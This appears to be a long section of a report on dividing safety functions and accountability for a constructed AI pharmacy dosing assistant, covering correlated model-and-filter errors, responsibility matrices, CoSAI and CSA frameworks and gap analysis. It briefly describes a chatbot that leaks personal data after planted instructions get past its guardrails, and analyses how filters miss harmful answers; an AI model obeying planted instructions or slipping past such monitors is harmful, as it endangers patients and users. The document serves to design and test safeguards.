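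The document's closest topic to F1 is value alignment, which means that an AI system behaves in line with human values and expectations. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on it. The suggested measures include adversarial testing and "value specification", which for a language model would usually mean a system prompt.

Skoglund and colleagues show how a safeguard can take over part of a requirement. Their example is an AI component that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. A bad estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, runaway heating. A simple monitor without AI reads the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. Engineers can then assign the strictest requirements to the monitor, which is easier to build reliably. This works fully only if the monitor can intervene for every way the AI can fail. Otherwise, engineers must divide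 the requirements between the monitor and the AI.

In the pharmacy, the leaflet-checking code suggested for F12 could serve as such a monitor. It would catch an excessive dose but not advice to combine two medicines that are dangerous together, so the model and the other safeguards would still have to cover that part of F1 and F3.

### Dividing a numerical requirement

The requirement table in the previous section contains no failure rates. In the constructed example, the pharmacy now requires that at most 0.5% of requests for a dangerous dose end with a harmful answer on the patient's screen. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that only the model and the vendor's filter can prevent such an answer from reaching the screen.

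The project team splits the 0.5% requirement into two limits whose product is 0.5%. The model may give a harmful answer to at most 5% of such requests, and the filter may miss at most 10% of harmful answers. The model provider tests the model and finds a rate of 4%. The filter vendor pairs each test request with a harmful answer written for the test and finds that the filter misses 10% of these answers. Both companies have met their limits. If the model's and filter's failures are independent, the joint rate is 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 0.4%, so the system also meets the requirement.

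But the misses may not be independent. A misspelt medicine or an unusual unit could confuse both the model and the filter, especially if they learned from similar text. The general formula for the rate at which both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. It follows from the definition of correlation. The first term is the rate for independent misses. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and multiplying it by r gives the covariance, the extra overlap. With r = 0.3, the result is 0.004 + 0.3 × 0.0588 = 0.0216. About 2.2% of dangerous requests now end with a harmful answer, more than four times the limit.

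| Correlation between misses (constructed example) | Both miss | Harmful answers per 10,000 dangerous requests | Share of the model's harmful answers that the filter stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 40 | 90% |
| 0.017 | 0.5% | 50 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 99 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 216 | 46% |
| 0.61 (the maximum at these miss rates) | 4.0% | 400 | 0% |

The system fails to meet the 0.5% target if the correlation exceeds 0.017. The last row is an upper limit, because the two components cannot both miss more often than the better one misses. If the team knows nothing about the correlation, it can be certain of meeting the target only if the model or the filter meets it alone.

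### How often language models make the same mistakes

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured errors shared between language models. None tested a dosing assistant with its filter, and only some of their figures fit the formula.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly had picked the same wrong option. The average was 42% for 349 models on 12,032 questions and 60% for 71 models on 14,042 questions, compared with 13% and 33% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed questions on Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

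These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from r but still matters for filters. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Similarly, if a filter makes the same error about a dose as the model, it will let the wrong dose through.

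In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven companies judged how the two sentences in a pair relate to each other, using 1,000 pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the 0.3 in the pharmacy example is not extreme. Kohli calculated that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. The task was hard, with individual error rates of 28% to 36%, but differences in difficulty between items explained only a small part of the shortfall.

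*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) is the study closest to the filter problem. It measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families and five sets of questions. It took each model's verdict from its output and also from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. After adjustment for the models' tendency to answer "yes", pairs of outputs jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims and pairs of probes 9.1%, with error correlations of 0.25 and 0.28. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors, close to the 46% that the pharmacy's filter stops at r = 0.3.

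A correlation measured at high error rates does not carry over directly to a model that misses 4%, because the maximum possible correlation depends on the miss rates. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also expressed the correlation as a fraction of its maximum, and found averages between 0.34 and 0.48. Applying these fractions to the pharmacy's miss rates gives a joint miss rate of about 1.6% to 2.1%. This is a rough estimate based on a different task. It may be too low because the models in the study judged fixed claims, and the researchers warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

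*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher average of 0.77 for three companies' models that forecast the answers to 568 questions. That figure does not belong in the formula because it compares the sizes of forecasting errors, not yes-or-no misses. Some of it may also come from events no forecaster could have foreseen.

### What correlated errors mean for the choice and testing of filters

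Buying the filter from a different company than the model has a limited effect on shared errors. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. This is partly because the models made so many errors that a large overlap would have occurred even without correlation. At the pharmacy's lower miss rates, correlation accounts for most of the overlap, so diversity should help more, but the same reduction in correlation would lower the joint miss rate only from about 2.5% to 1.9%.

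The pharmacy could add more filters, since any one filter that recognises the danger can stop an answer, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to recognise it. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right 98.4% of the time. But extra filters also block more harmless answers, and they cannot stop an error that they all share. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. A safeguard of a different kind, such as code that compares doses with the leaflet, seems a better addition than another language model, though the team would still need to test whether it fails on the same requests.

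The team can also state the filter's requirement as a share of the model's harmful answers. If the model gives harmful answers to 4% of dangerous requests, the filter must miss no more than 12.5% *of those answers* to keep the joint rate at 0.5%. The vendor then has to test the filter on harmful answers that this model has given. R3 in the requirement table calls for testing the filters with dangerous answers, but answers that testers wrote would not reveal the correlation.

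Testing the assembled assistant measures the joint rate without assuming anything about correlation. About 600 dangerous requests with no harmful answers would support the 0.5% limit with 95% confidence, provided that the requests resemble those of real patients. An assistant that only just meets the limit would need a much larger test, because it would probably give at least one harmful answer in 600 requests. The team also has to repeat the test after each model update. A new version could still miss 4% of requests but fail on different ones, which would change the joint rate even though both companies still met their shares.

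## Assigning each function to an organisation

The pharmacy's tables show which components perform each safety function. A component cannot be held accountable for a failure, so the companies also have to decide which organisation will be. They could start by looking up who owns each component, which they can do for all the functions at once by multiplying two matrices.

### Multiplying functions by owners

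The functional allocation table can be written as a matrix A, with a 1 for each × and a 0 for each empty cell. It has 12 rows for the functions and eight columns for the components. A second matrix, B, has eight rows for the components and one column for each party, with a 1 where the party owns the component. In the constructed example, the model provider owns the model and the safety filter that comes with it. The platform provider owns the cloud gateway, and the vendor owns the application code. The pharmacy owns the records database, the order system, the monitoring dashboard and the pharmacist's desk, while the patient owns none of the components.

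The product C = AB has one row for each function and one column for each party. Its entry for function *i* and party *k* is

Cᵢₖ = Aᵢ₁B₁ₖ + Aᵢ₂B₂ₖ + … + Aᵢ₈B₈ₖ

Each term equals 1 only if a component performs the function and belongs to the party, so the sum counts the components that meet both conditions. For F3, the provider's filter adds 1 to the model provider's entry, and the application code adds 1 to the vendor's. Every party with an entry above zero is a candidate owner of the function.

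The companies filled in the last column of the table not from the product but by asking who should answer for each function, regardless of who owns the components.

| Function (constructed example) | Model provider | Platform provider | Vendor | Pharmacy | Patient | Accountable party, assigned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Refuse dangerous dosing advice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Model provider |
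| F2 Screen incoming text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Vendor |
| F3 Screen answers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Vendor |
| F4 Restrict access to records | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Pharmacy |
| F5 Require approval of orders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Pharmacy |
| F6 Pass emergencies to a human | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Pharmacy |
| F7 Record actions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Platform provider |
| F8 Watch the records for harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Pharmacy |
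| F9 Stop the assistant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Vendor and pharmacy |
| F10 Re-test after a model update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| F11 Report serious incidents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pharmacy |
| F12 Check advice against the leaflet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Patient |

The product identifies the correct accountable party only for F1, F5, F7 and F8. For F3, F4 and F6, the accountable party is one of two or three candidates, and the product gives no reason to prefer it. For F2, the only candidate is the wrong company, and for F9, the pharmacy is missing.

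F10, F11 and F12 have no candidate owners because they have no component. A row of zeros in A gives a row of zeros in C whatever B contains, so no information about ownership can produce candidates for them. If the team prints only a list of candidate owners, all three functions will be missing. Yet F11 has an obvious owner, the pharmacy, which hears of incidents first and can report them by telephone.

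The product also treats a component's owner as answerable for everything the component does. The cloud gateway performs F7, because it keeps the logs, and F9, because it can cut off calls to the model. The platform provider can answer for the logs, but it can hardly answer for stopping the assistant, since it never sees a complaint and cannot tell that patients are getting bad advice. Likewise, the model provider runs the filter that screens incoming text, but the vendor decided which messages and documents reach the model and chose to rely on that filter.

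The counts are not shares of responsibility either. The pharmacy's 2 for F5 means only that it owns two of the components involved. If the vendor split its answer filter into three programs, its count for F3 would rise from 1 to 3, but its duties would stay the same.

Part of the trouble is that "owns" could mean that a party builds, runs, configures or can switch off a component. Each meaning gives a different matrix B. If the vendor sets how strict the provider's filter is, a matrix of who configures what would make the vendor a candidate for F2. A team could compute the product once for each meaning and combine the results. This would lengthen the list of candidates, but F10, F11 and F12 would still be missing.

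### The pharmacy's responsibility matrix

Direct assignment means identifying, for each function, who knows enough to judge whether it was done and has the authority to get it done. The model provider is accountable for F1 because only it can retrain the model. The vendor is accountable for F2 and F3 because it assembled the product and can test the filters on harmful answers that this model has given. Five functions go to the pharmacy, which keeps the patient records, employs the pharmacists and receives the complaints. The patient is assigned F12 by default, because the leaflet is in the medicine box.

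A responsibility matrix records these decisions along with other kinds of involvement. The usual format is RACI, which stands for responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the work), consulted (beforehand) and informed (afterwards). The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* uses RACI to define security roles for AI systems.

| Function (constructed example) | Model provider | Platform provider | Vendor | Pharmacy | Patient |
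|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Refuse dangerous dosing advice | A, R | | R | C | |
| F2 Screen incoming text | R | | A | I | |
| F3 Screen answers | R | | A, R | C | |
| F4 Restrict access to records | | | R | A, R | |
| F5 Require approval of orders | | | | A, R | I |
| F6 Pass emergencies to a human | R | | R | A, R | |
| F7 Record actions | | A, R | C | I | |
| F8 Watch the records for harm | | | I | A, R | |
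| F9 Stop the assistant | | R | A, R | A | I |
| F10 Re-test after a model update | | | | | |
| F11 Report serious incidents | I | | I | A | |
| F12 Check advice against the leaflet | | | | | A, R |

F1 has two responsible parties because the vendor's system prompt can weaken or strengthen the model's refusals. The vendor is accountable for F2, but the model provider does the work. F11 has an A but no R because the pharmacy has accepted that it must report incidents but has not assigned the task to anyone.

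An A in the pharmacy's column identifies only the organisation. The pharmacy needs a second matrix of its own, with job titles across the top, so that night-shift staff can find out whom to call.

### Causal and consequential responsibility

In software engineering, Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* separates causal responsibility, the task of making something happen, from consequential responsibility, which means getting the blame or credit for it. Software can hold causal responsibility, but only a person, a role or an organisation can hold consequential responsibility. Porter and colleagues instead use "causal responsibility" to mean having been a cause of harm, whether or not one had a task to perform.

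In Sommerville's terms, the functional allocation table and the R entries in the responsibility matrix record causal responsibility, while the A entries record consequential responsibility.

Sommerville writes consequential responsibilities as goals, each with the evidence that would show whether someone met it. For the security of a building, one goal is that no unauthorised person enters a controlled area, and the evidence includes entry logs and reports of damage. A causal responsibility is more specific, such as a janitor checking every two hours, outside working hours, that the doors are locked. If the janitor followed the procedure and an intruder still got in, the blame may belong to whoever designed the procedure. Similarly, for F5, if a pharmacist follows a procedure that allows 20 seconds for each order and approves a wrong one, the blame may belong to the manager who designed the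 procedure.

Somebody must also have the authority to judge whether a responsibility was met and to reassign the work. Problems arise when that authority differs from the ordinary chain of command. Sommerville gives the example of a hospital that researchers observed. A bed manager had consequential responsibility for finding beds for incoming patients. An admissions secretary allocated the beds from a database, which ward nurses were supposed to update whenever a patient left.

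The database was rarely accurate. Nurses put patients before data entry, so updates came late or not at all. Sometimes they left a free bed unlisted so that the hospital could not give it to someone else and cancel the operation of a patient they knew. The manager with authority over bed allocation could not order them to stop, because they reported to a nursing director in another branch of the organisation. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager telephoned the wards or walked round the hospital to look. Even the administrators accepted that this was often the best way to balance the patients' needs against their own.

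A responsibility matrix for that hospital would have looked orderly, with an A for the bed manager and an R for the nurses. The pharmacy's matrix has similar rows. The pharmacy is accountable for F4 and F6, but both depend on vendor engineers who do not take orders from it. Sommerville considers sharing responsibility harder to analyse and carry out when the parties belong to different organisations. Contracts often define shared responsibility poorly or leave it implicit, and courts usually clarify it only after something has failed.

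### What two accountable parties might mean

F9 has two accountable parties, the vendor and the pharmacy, and the letters do not show how the two divide the task. Sommerville describes three ways of sharing a responsibility, and each would give F9 a different meaning.

With *joint responsibility*, the parties decide among themselves how to do the work and can change the arrangement as they go. Sommerville's example is a three-person team that produces a newsletter. If F9 works like this, the vendor and the pharmacy would have to agree on who acts while the assistant is giving bad advice.

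Under *divided responsibility*, who is responsible depends on the circumstances. For example, a junior doctor on night duty treats patients who get worse, but has to call a more experienced doctor for cases beyond the junior's competence. Similarly, the vendor could stop the assistant for technical faults and the pharmacy for medical ones. They would still need a rule for faults that look technical but turn out to be medical, such as a garbled unit in a dose.

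In *delegated responsibility*, one party passes some or all of the work to another but keeps the consequential responsibility. For example, a university admissions officer lets a secretary decide routine applications but takes back the unusual ones. If the pharmacy delegated the stop control in this way, the vendor would operate it on the pharmacy's behalf, and only the pharmacy would have an A.

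A team that finds two A entries should therefore first ask which arrangement each party has in mind, since they may differ. The vendor may think it handles only technical faults, while the pharmacy believes it has delegated every kind of stop to the vendor.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's one-owner rule

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wants to rule out double entries. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved in May 2026, sets the principle of "exactly one accountable party per activity". CoSAI's announcement (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors.

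CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It also defines eight types of actor, which it calls "personas". Four resemble parties in the pharmacy example: model providers, platform providers, application developers and users. The other four are data providers, companies that run models for others ("model serving"), people who govern AI within an organisation, and "agentic" providers. Agentic providers supply software for building agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions with tools.

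The matrices for three of the layers list components and mark each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. They have at most five columns for the eight personas. Data providers, model serving and governance have no column, and the user shares one with the organisation that deploys the system. The pharmacy and its patients would therefore appear as a single party, and readers couldn't tell which of them is assigned F12.

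CoSAI illustrates the framework with a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker gets planted instructions past its guardrails. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from each other, and the application developer for guardrails and access controls. The deploying organisation is accountable for deciding which data the chatbot could access and for having an incident plan. Because each party is accountable for a separate part of the defence, an investigator can ask which part failed and who has to repair it.

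CoSAI's wording of the rule varies. CoSAI requires exactly one accountable party per component in one passage of the framework, and one per activity in another. In the announcement, it requires one *responsible* party per component. In the pharmacy, the vendor would be accountable for the application code as a component, while the pharmacy is accountable for F6, an activity that the same code helps to perform. If the code fails to transfer an overdose patient to the pharmacist, the vendor is accountable under the per-component wording, but the pharmacy is accountable under the per-activity wording.

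### Where the framework departs from the rule

The component matrices follow the rule, with exactly one accountable party in each of the 17 rows. A separate table on the evidence each layer requires has two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable in the evidence table | Accountable in the component matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Governance, regulation, decisions about how to use AI | User or organisation | No matrix |
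| Information | Access rights, content filtering, employees' use of outside AI tools | User or organisation; model provider | User or organisation; model provider; AI service provider |
| Application | Products built on models | Application developer; agentic provider | Application developer |
| Platform | Hosting, model safety, customisation of models | Platform provider; model provider | Platform provider; model provider |
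| Model provider | Training data and model development | Model provider | No matrix |

Two of these three double entries are defensible, because the components within the information and platform layers have different owners. The double entry for the application layer is inconsistent. It requires the agentic provider to produce evidence, yet the layer's matrix makes the application developer accountable for all four components and gives the agentic provider only a supporting role.

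The duty may come from CoSAI's autonomy levels, which it adapts from a scale for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the AI does | Who is accountable for its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0–L1 | Gives information, or takes single steps that a person starts | User or organisation |
| L2–L3 | Acts after a person approves, or within limits while a person watches | Application developer |
| L4–L5 | Acts alone, with people handling exceptions or reviewing afterwards | Agentic provider and application developer, in "shared accountability" |

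CoSAI therefore gives up its own rule at L4 and L5, where people supervise the systems least. It keeps the deploying organisation accountable for setting the agent's boundaries, and at L5 it advises organisations to demand accountability clauses in their contracts with agentic providers. But it does not explain how the deployer and the provider should divide their share of the accountability.

Under these levels, one party can also change another's duties. The pharmacy's assistant prepares refills for a pharmacist to approve, which fits L2, so the vendor is accountable for its behaviour. If the pharmacy let the assistant release routine refills alone and kept pharmacists for the exceptions, the assistant would move to L4. The vendor would then share accountability with the supplier of its agent software, although neither company made the change. CoSAI asks organisations to record the level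 of any agent at L3 or above and review it every quarter, but this helps only if the pharmacy tells the vendor about the change.

Other parts of the framework assign responsibility less precisely. On a managed platform like the vendor's, CoSAI lists responsibility for documents that an application retrieves and passes to the model as "Shared". In the pharmacy, these documents include the leaflet text, so section 3's example of a leaflet for a similarly named medicine would have no single owner. When a customer rents only infrastructure, the framework's overview of cloud services assigns all five layers to both parties. The customer's entry is "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as full accountability, and the provider's is "provider-managed", which it defines as owning and operating the layers.

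Filtering is the hardest case for the pharmacy, because three rows could apply to F3:

- "Content filtering and moderation", in the information layer, makes the model provider accountable and the user or organisation responsible.
- "Application safety systems", in the application layer, makes the application developer accountable.
- "Model safety and security systems", in the platform layer, makes the model provider accountable and leaves the user or organisation uninvolved.

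Each row obeys the rule, but the owner of the answer filter depends on which row the team chooses. If the model provider lists it under application safety and the vendor lists it under content filtering, each will think the other is accountable. RSA Conference, which organises security conferences, divides the work differently again, assigning prompt filtering to application providers and runtime guardrails to companies that integrate models into platforms. The pharmacy avoids the problem by assigning the function "screen answers" to the vendor, whatever the filter is called.

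The framework is clearer than the pharmacy's matrix on F9. CoSAI makes application developers responsible for building the means for a person to intervene, and organisations accountable for the policies and training that govern its use. Under that split, the vendor would have an R and the pharmacy would have the only A.

CoSAI leaves the consequences for a party that fails in its duty to regulation, contracts and each organisation's own policies, and advises companies to settle remedies in their contracts. If nobody can enforce an A, the pharmacy knows which company to call but cannot make it act. The framework also lists faster responses from vendors and less finger-pointing among its benefits, but gives no measurements of either.

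The incidents that CoSAI cites do not test the rule. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. CoSAI's explanation is that no one at the airline was clearly responsible for what the chatbot could promise. That may be right, but the tribunal held the company as a whole responsible, and naming an owner would have helped only if that person had checked the chatbot's answers.

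### Ownership in the AI Controls Matrix

The first version of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, released in July 2025, is a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Each objective describes a safeguard that an organisation should have, such as a policy for audits. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the 2026 update expands the coverage and includes a dedicated domain for model security.

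The AI Controls Matrix has "applicability and ownership" columns that show whom each control concerns. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, some controls belong to the model provider, some to the customer, and some to several parties. Shared ownership is therefore a normal entry in the matrix, whereas CoSAI tries to exclude it.

However, sharing a control often means only that each organisation does the same task separately. The first control requires audit policies, and the shared instructions in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* require each provider to define the scope of its own policy. Five companies can share this control without depending on one another, because each writes its own document. Sharing F6 does create a dependency, because the vendor's transfer code runs only if the model recognises the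 overdose.

The role definitions follow the same pattern. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) make the application provider "responsible and accountable" for controls within its own infrastructure and products. In the general description of the matrix, the other service providers and the customer are only "responsible", and the definition of a model provider contains neither word. The patient has no role. Each organisation could pass an audit of its own controls even if the transfer of emergencies between them failed.

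Organisations also choose their controls separately. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes how an organisation identifies the AI systems it needs to protect, selects the controls that fit its role, puts them in place and assesses them. The vendor and the pharmacy could each do this without seeing which controls the other selected.

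The customer is responsible for part of the remedy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to check that the customer's policy clearly maps the cloud provider's responsibilities and that its contracts include audit requirements for vendors. The pharmacy in the example would have to keep that map, and could use the responsibility matrix above if the other companies have agreed to their entries.

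### One owner or several

CoSAI argues for single owners because, when an incident crosses several companies, each can plausibly think that another should act, and the response stalls. Sommerville gives a reason to share critical responsibilities, which is that a sole holder may be ill or asleep when the need arises. This is a reason to have several people who can do the work, but one party can still be accountable for it. For example, two pharmacists and a vendor engineer could all be able to stop the assistant, while one manager is accountable for ensuring that someone can do so at any hour.

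The legal scholars Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) challenge the single-owner approach more directly in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*. They argue that designing, deploying and using a complex technology are not separate stages. Companies keep developing products after release, often with data from users, so control is split among many parties. Liability law aims to assign blame to one party at each stage, which leaves gaps where the stages meet.

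Custers and colleagues propose replacing gaps in liability with overlaps. The law would presume every party liable unless it could prove that it had no control at all, and would divide the liability in proportion to each party's control. A party that could have acted would still be liable if it did nothing. They expect such rules to bring manufacturers and users together earlier, because a manufacturer that never consulted users could be liable for that omission.

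They also distinguish a duty to signal a risk from a duty to solve it. If the platform provider notices that the assistant's error messages have doubled overnight, it can tell the vendor, even though it cannot repair the model or judge the medical danger. The pharmacy's matrix lists no such task for the platform provider.

Someone who favours giving each function a single owner can accept much of this. Liability determines who pays after harm, while an accountable party has to make sure beforehand that a function works. Several companies could share the cost of an injury that one of them was assigned to prevent. A duty to signal can also be treated as a separate function, with the platform provider as its only accountable party.

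Splitting functions still leaves the gaps between stages that worry Custers and colleagues. If the model provider answers only for recognising an overdose, the vendor only for the transfer and the pharmacy only for picking up, a patient can get lost between stages even if each part passed its tests. Somebody therefore has to answer for the whole of F6 as well. The vendor and the pharmacy would then both answer for a failed transfer, the vendor for its code and the pharmacy for the patient who never reached a person. Their responsibilities would overlap, but each would know what it has to do.

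Custers and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of their proposal. Companies might innovate less, avoid working together, or choose not to learn how a technology works so that they can later deny having had control. They would also dispute their shares. Custers and colleagues reply that a dispute at least involves every party, whereas a victim facing a liability gap may have no one to claim against. This reply is persuasive for compensation, which can wait for a court, but much weaker for F9, because patients continue to receive bad advice while the companies argue.

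Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm from AI leaves too many responsible people, while other philosophers fear that it leaves none. His argument concerns answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has harmed. On his account, people are answerable, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. For example, a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an answer and would wrong them by walking away.

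When an AI system injures someone, many of the people who built, tested, sold or used it meet both conditions. Each person's responsibility stays the same as more people become involved, because a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance" and argues that it creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is not feasible and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust.

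A matrix with one A in each row singles out a few organisations, so the objection applies to it. It is less certain how far the argument covers safety functions, because many of them fail through inaction, as when nobody stops the assistant, and Kiener sets aside the difficulties that omissions raise for the link between causing an outcome and being responsible for it. The objection still holds if omissions are left out, though, because several companies in the pharmacy example plainly contributed to the answers that patients see.

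Kiener also suggests that people can take responsibility by declaring that they do, so that others may hold them answerable without choosing them arbitrarily. A company that agrees in advance to be accountable for a function makes such a declaration. The other parties remain answerable to an injured patient, but everyone knows whom to approach first. This works only for entries that the party has accepted. No patient has agreed to F12, so the A in the patient's column is still the kind of arbitrary choice that Kiener warns against.

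## Checking the tables for gaps

Some faults in the pharmacy's responsibility matrix are easy to see, such as the empty row for F10, but others look like ordinary entries. The pharmacy is listed as accountable for F8, watching the records for harm, but that entry doesn't show whether anyone at the pharmacy can open the records. A gap analysis therefore has to include both counting entries in the tables and questioning the people who are supposed to do the work.

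### The procedure

The steps below combine counts that a spreadsheet can do with review questions adapted from Sommerville.

1. Fix the list of functions and the version of the system. Write down the model version, the system prompt, the filter settings and the date.
2. Count the accountable parties in each row of the responsibility matrix, and flag any row with none or more than one. Then count the responsible parties, and flag any row with none.
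3. Look down the columns and flag every component and every organisation that has no function.
4. Trace each requirement to whatever should satisfy it and to a check that verifies it. See whether the check has a verdict for the current version.
5. Ask whether each owner knows about the function, has authority over the people who do the work, has access to the necessary information and controls, has enough time, and has a backup.
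6. Rank the gaps by the harm they could allow, give each one an owner and a deadline, and repeat steps 2 to 5 on the repaired tables.

Step 1 prevents the team from mixing answers about different systems. If the vendor rewrites the system prompt halfway through the review, half of the answers may describe the old version of the assistant. Sommerville thinks a responsibility model only needs to be accurate when people are planning a change, because it is mainly used to support discussion. That standard is too lenient for a matrix that staff use during an incident to find out whom to call.

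In step 3, an empty column can mean that a component is unnecessary, or that nobody has asked its supplier to do anything. A party that has a task but no column is harder to spot. *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis* (Simpson, 2017) describes such a case in the emergency plan for the area around the Hunterston nuclear power stations in Scotland. The plan relied on the Ministry of Defence for extra radiation monitoring, but did not list it among the agencies with agreed actions, include it in the distribution list, or specify who would call it. The leaflet database likewise has no column in the pharmacy's tables, although the assistant depends on it.

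### Six vulnerabilities and two authority faults

Sommerville defines a "responsibility vulnerability" as a system state that can lead to someone failing to carry out a responsibility, and to the wider system failing as a result. There are six types. Two further faults arise when authority over a task does not match how an organisation manages its people.

| Fault | What is wrong | Data needed to detect it |
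|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody has the task | A full list of tasks, including those that arise when something goes wrong, with an owner for each |
| Duplicated | Several parties each believe that the task is theirs | Each party's own account of what it will do and when |
| Uncommunicated | The owner does not know about the task | Evidence that the owner received and accepted it |
| Misassigned | The owner lacks the competence or resources | What the task demands, and the owner's skills, information and access |
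| Overloaded | The owner cannot do all of its tasks properly | All of the owner's tasks, how much work each takes, and which can coincide |
| Fragile | A critical task has no backup owner | Staff rotas, deputies, and how long the task can wait |
| Responsibility without authority | The owner cannot make others do the necessary work | The people on whom the owner depends, and who can give them instructions |
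| Conflicting authorities | A person's manager and the authority for the task make competing demands | Who manages the person, who judges the task, and what each gives priority |

A responsibility matrix is enough to detect the first fault if its list of functions is complete. It can also reveal a duplicated task if both parties have an A in the same row. Sommerville expects this to be rare, because duplication usually arises where two responsibilities partly overlap. In the pharmacy, F3 and F12 can both involve checking a dose, but each has one accountable party, so counting the A's in each row won't reveal the overlap.

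Unassigned tasks are most common where designers have considered only normal operation. A team can look for them by asking who takes over when each function fails. If the records database is down, for example, somebody has to decide whether pharmacists may still approve orders.

Sommerville recommends looking for authority faults by comparing the organisation's management structure with a chart of who has authority over each task. One such fault occurs when a manager must cut a department's costs but someone else decides on staffing. When the tasks span more than one company, the team also has to read the contracts. Authorities could also conflict within the pharmacy if a safety manager judges how carefully pharmacists review orders under F5 while a shift manager sets a target for orders per hour.

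### What counting finds in the pharmacy's tables

In the constructed example, counting the accountable parties flags two rows, F10 and F9.

F10, re-testing after a model update, has no owner. The model provider tests every new version, as the vendor had assumed, but it does so without the vendor's system prompt, the second filter or the leaflets. Its tests therefore cannot show how the assembled assistant will behave.

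F9, stopping the assistant, has two owners, so each may wait for the other to act. Sommerville's definition of duplication points to another danger, that both act but understand the task differently. For example, the pharmacy might stop the assistant because it has given out a wrong dose, and the vendor's engineer might see that the service is down, find no technical fault and start it again.

The count of responsible parties also flags F11, reporting serious incidents, which has an A but no R.

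Step 3 flags nothing, because every component and every party in the tables has at least one function. Step 4 flags R10, R11 and R12, which have no component. Step 2 already showed that nobody is doing the work behind R10 and R11, but the matrix lists the patient as the owner of F12. To find out whether F12 is a gap, the team has to learn what patients know.

### Gaps behind ordinary entries

Step 5 requires interviews, which a matrix can help to plan. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype for outside assessments of AI. Its interviewers used a matrix of groups and development stages, and added questions where a group was likely to have much of the responsibility. One question was who takes accountability when something goes wrong.

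Sommerville warns that people who are simply asked about their responsibilities may struggle to describe them or may forget some. They should find it easier to answer a question about a particular event, such as "A patient types at 2 a.m. that she has swallowed twenty tablets. Who answers her?" In the constructed example, questions like this uncover three gaps in rows that have exactly one accountable party.

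The pharmacy cannot read the records it is supposed to watch under F8. Only the vendor's account can access the cloud gateway's logs, and the pharmacy's dashboard receives the number of conversations but not their text. The demonstration for R8 had passed because the vendor loaded sample conversations into the dashboard. In Sommerville's terms, F8 is misassigned because its owner lacks the resources for it. The pharmacy also has responsibility without authority, since the platform provider takes instructions from its customer, the vendor.

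F6 fails at night because the pharmacist's desk is empty from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The model recognises the emergency and the application code transfers the conversation, but it then waits in a queue until morning. This makes F6 fragile. R6 requires staged conversations at night, which would have exposed the gap, but the team staged them only during the day and recorded a pass.

F12 requires customers to check the assistant's advice against the leaflet, but neither the website nor the assistant mentions this task, so the function is uncommunicated. A notice would fix this but might leave another fault. Some patients ask the assistant because they cannot follow the leaflet, and for them F12 would still be misassigned.

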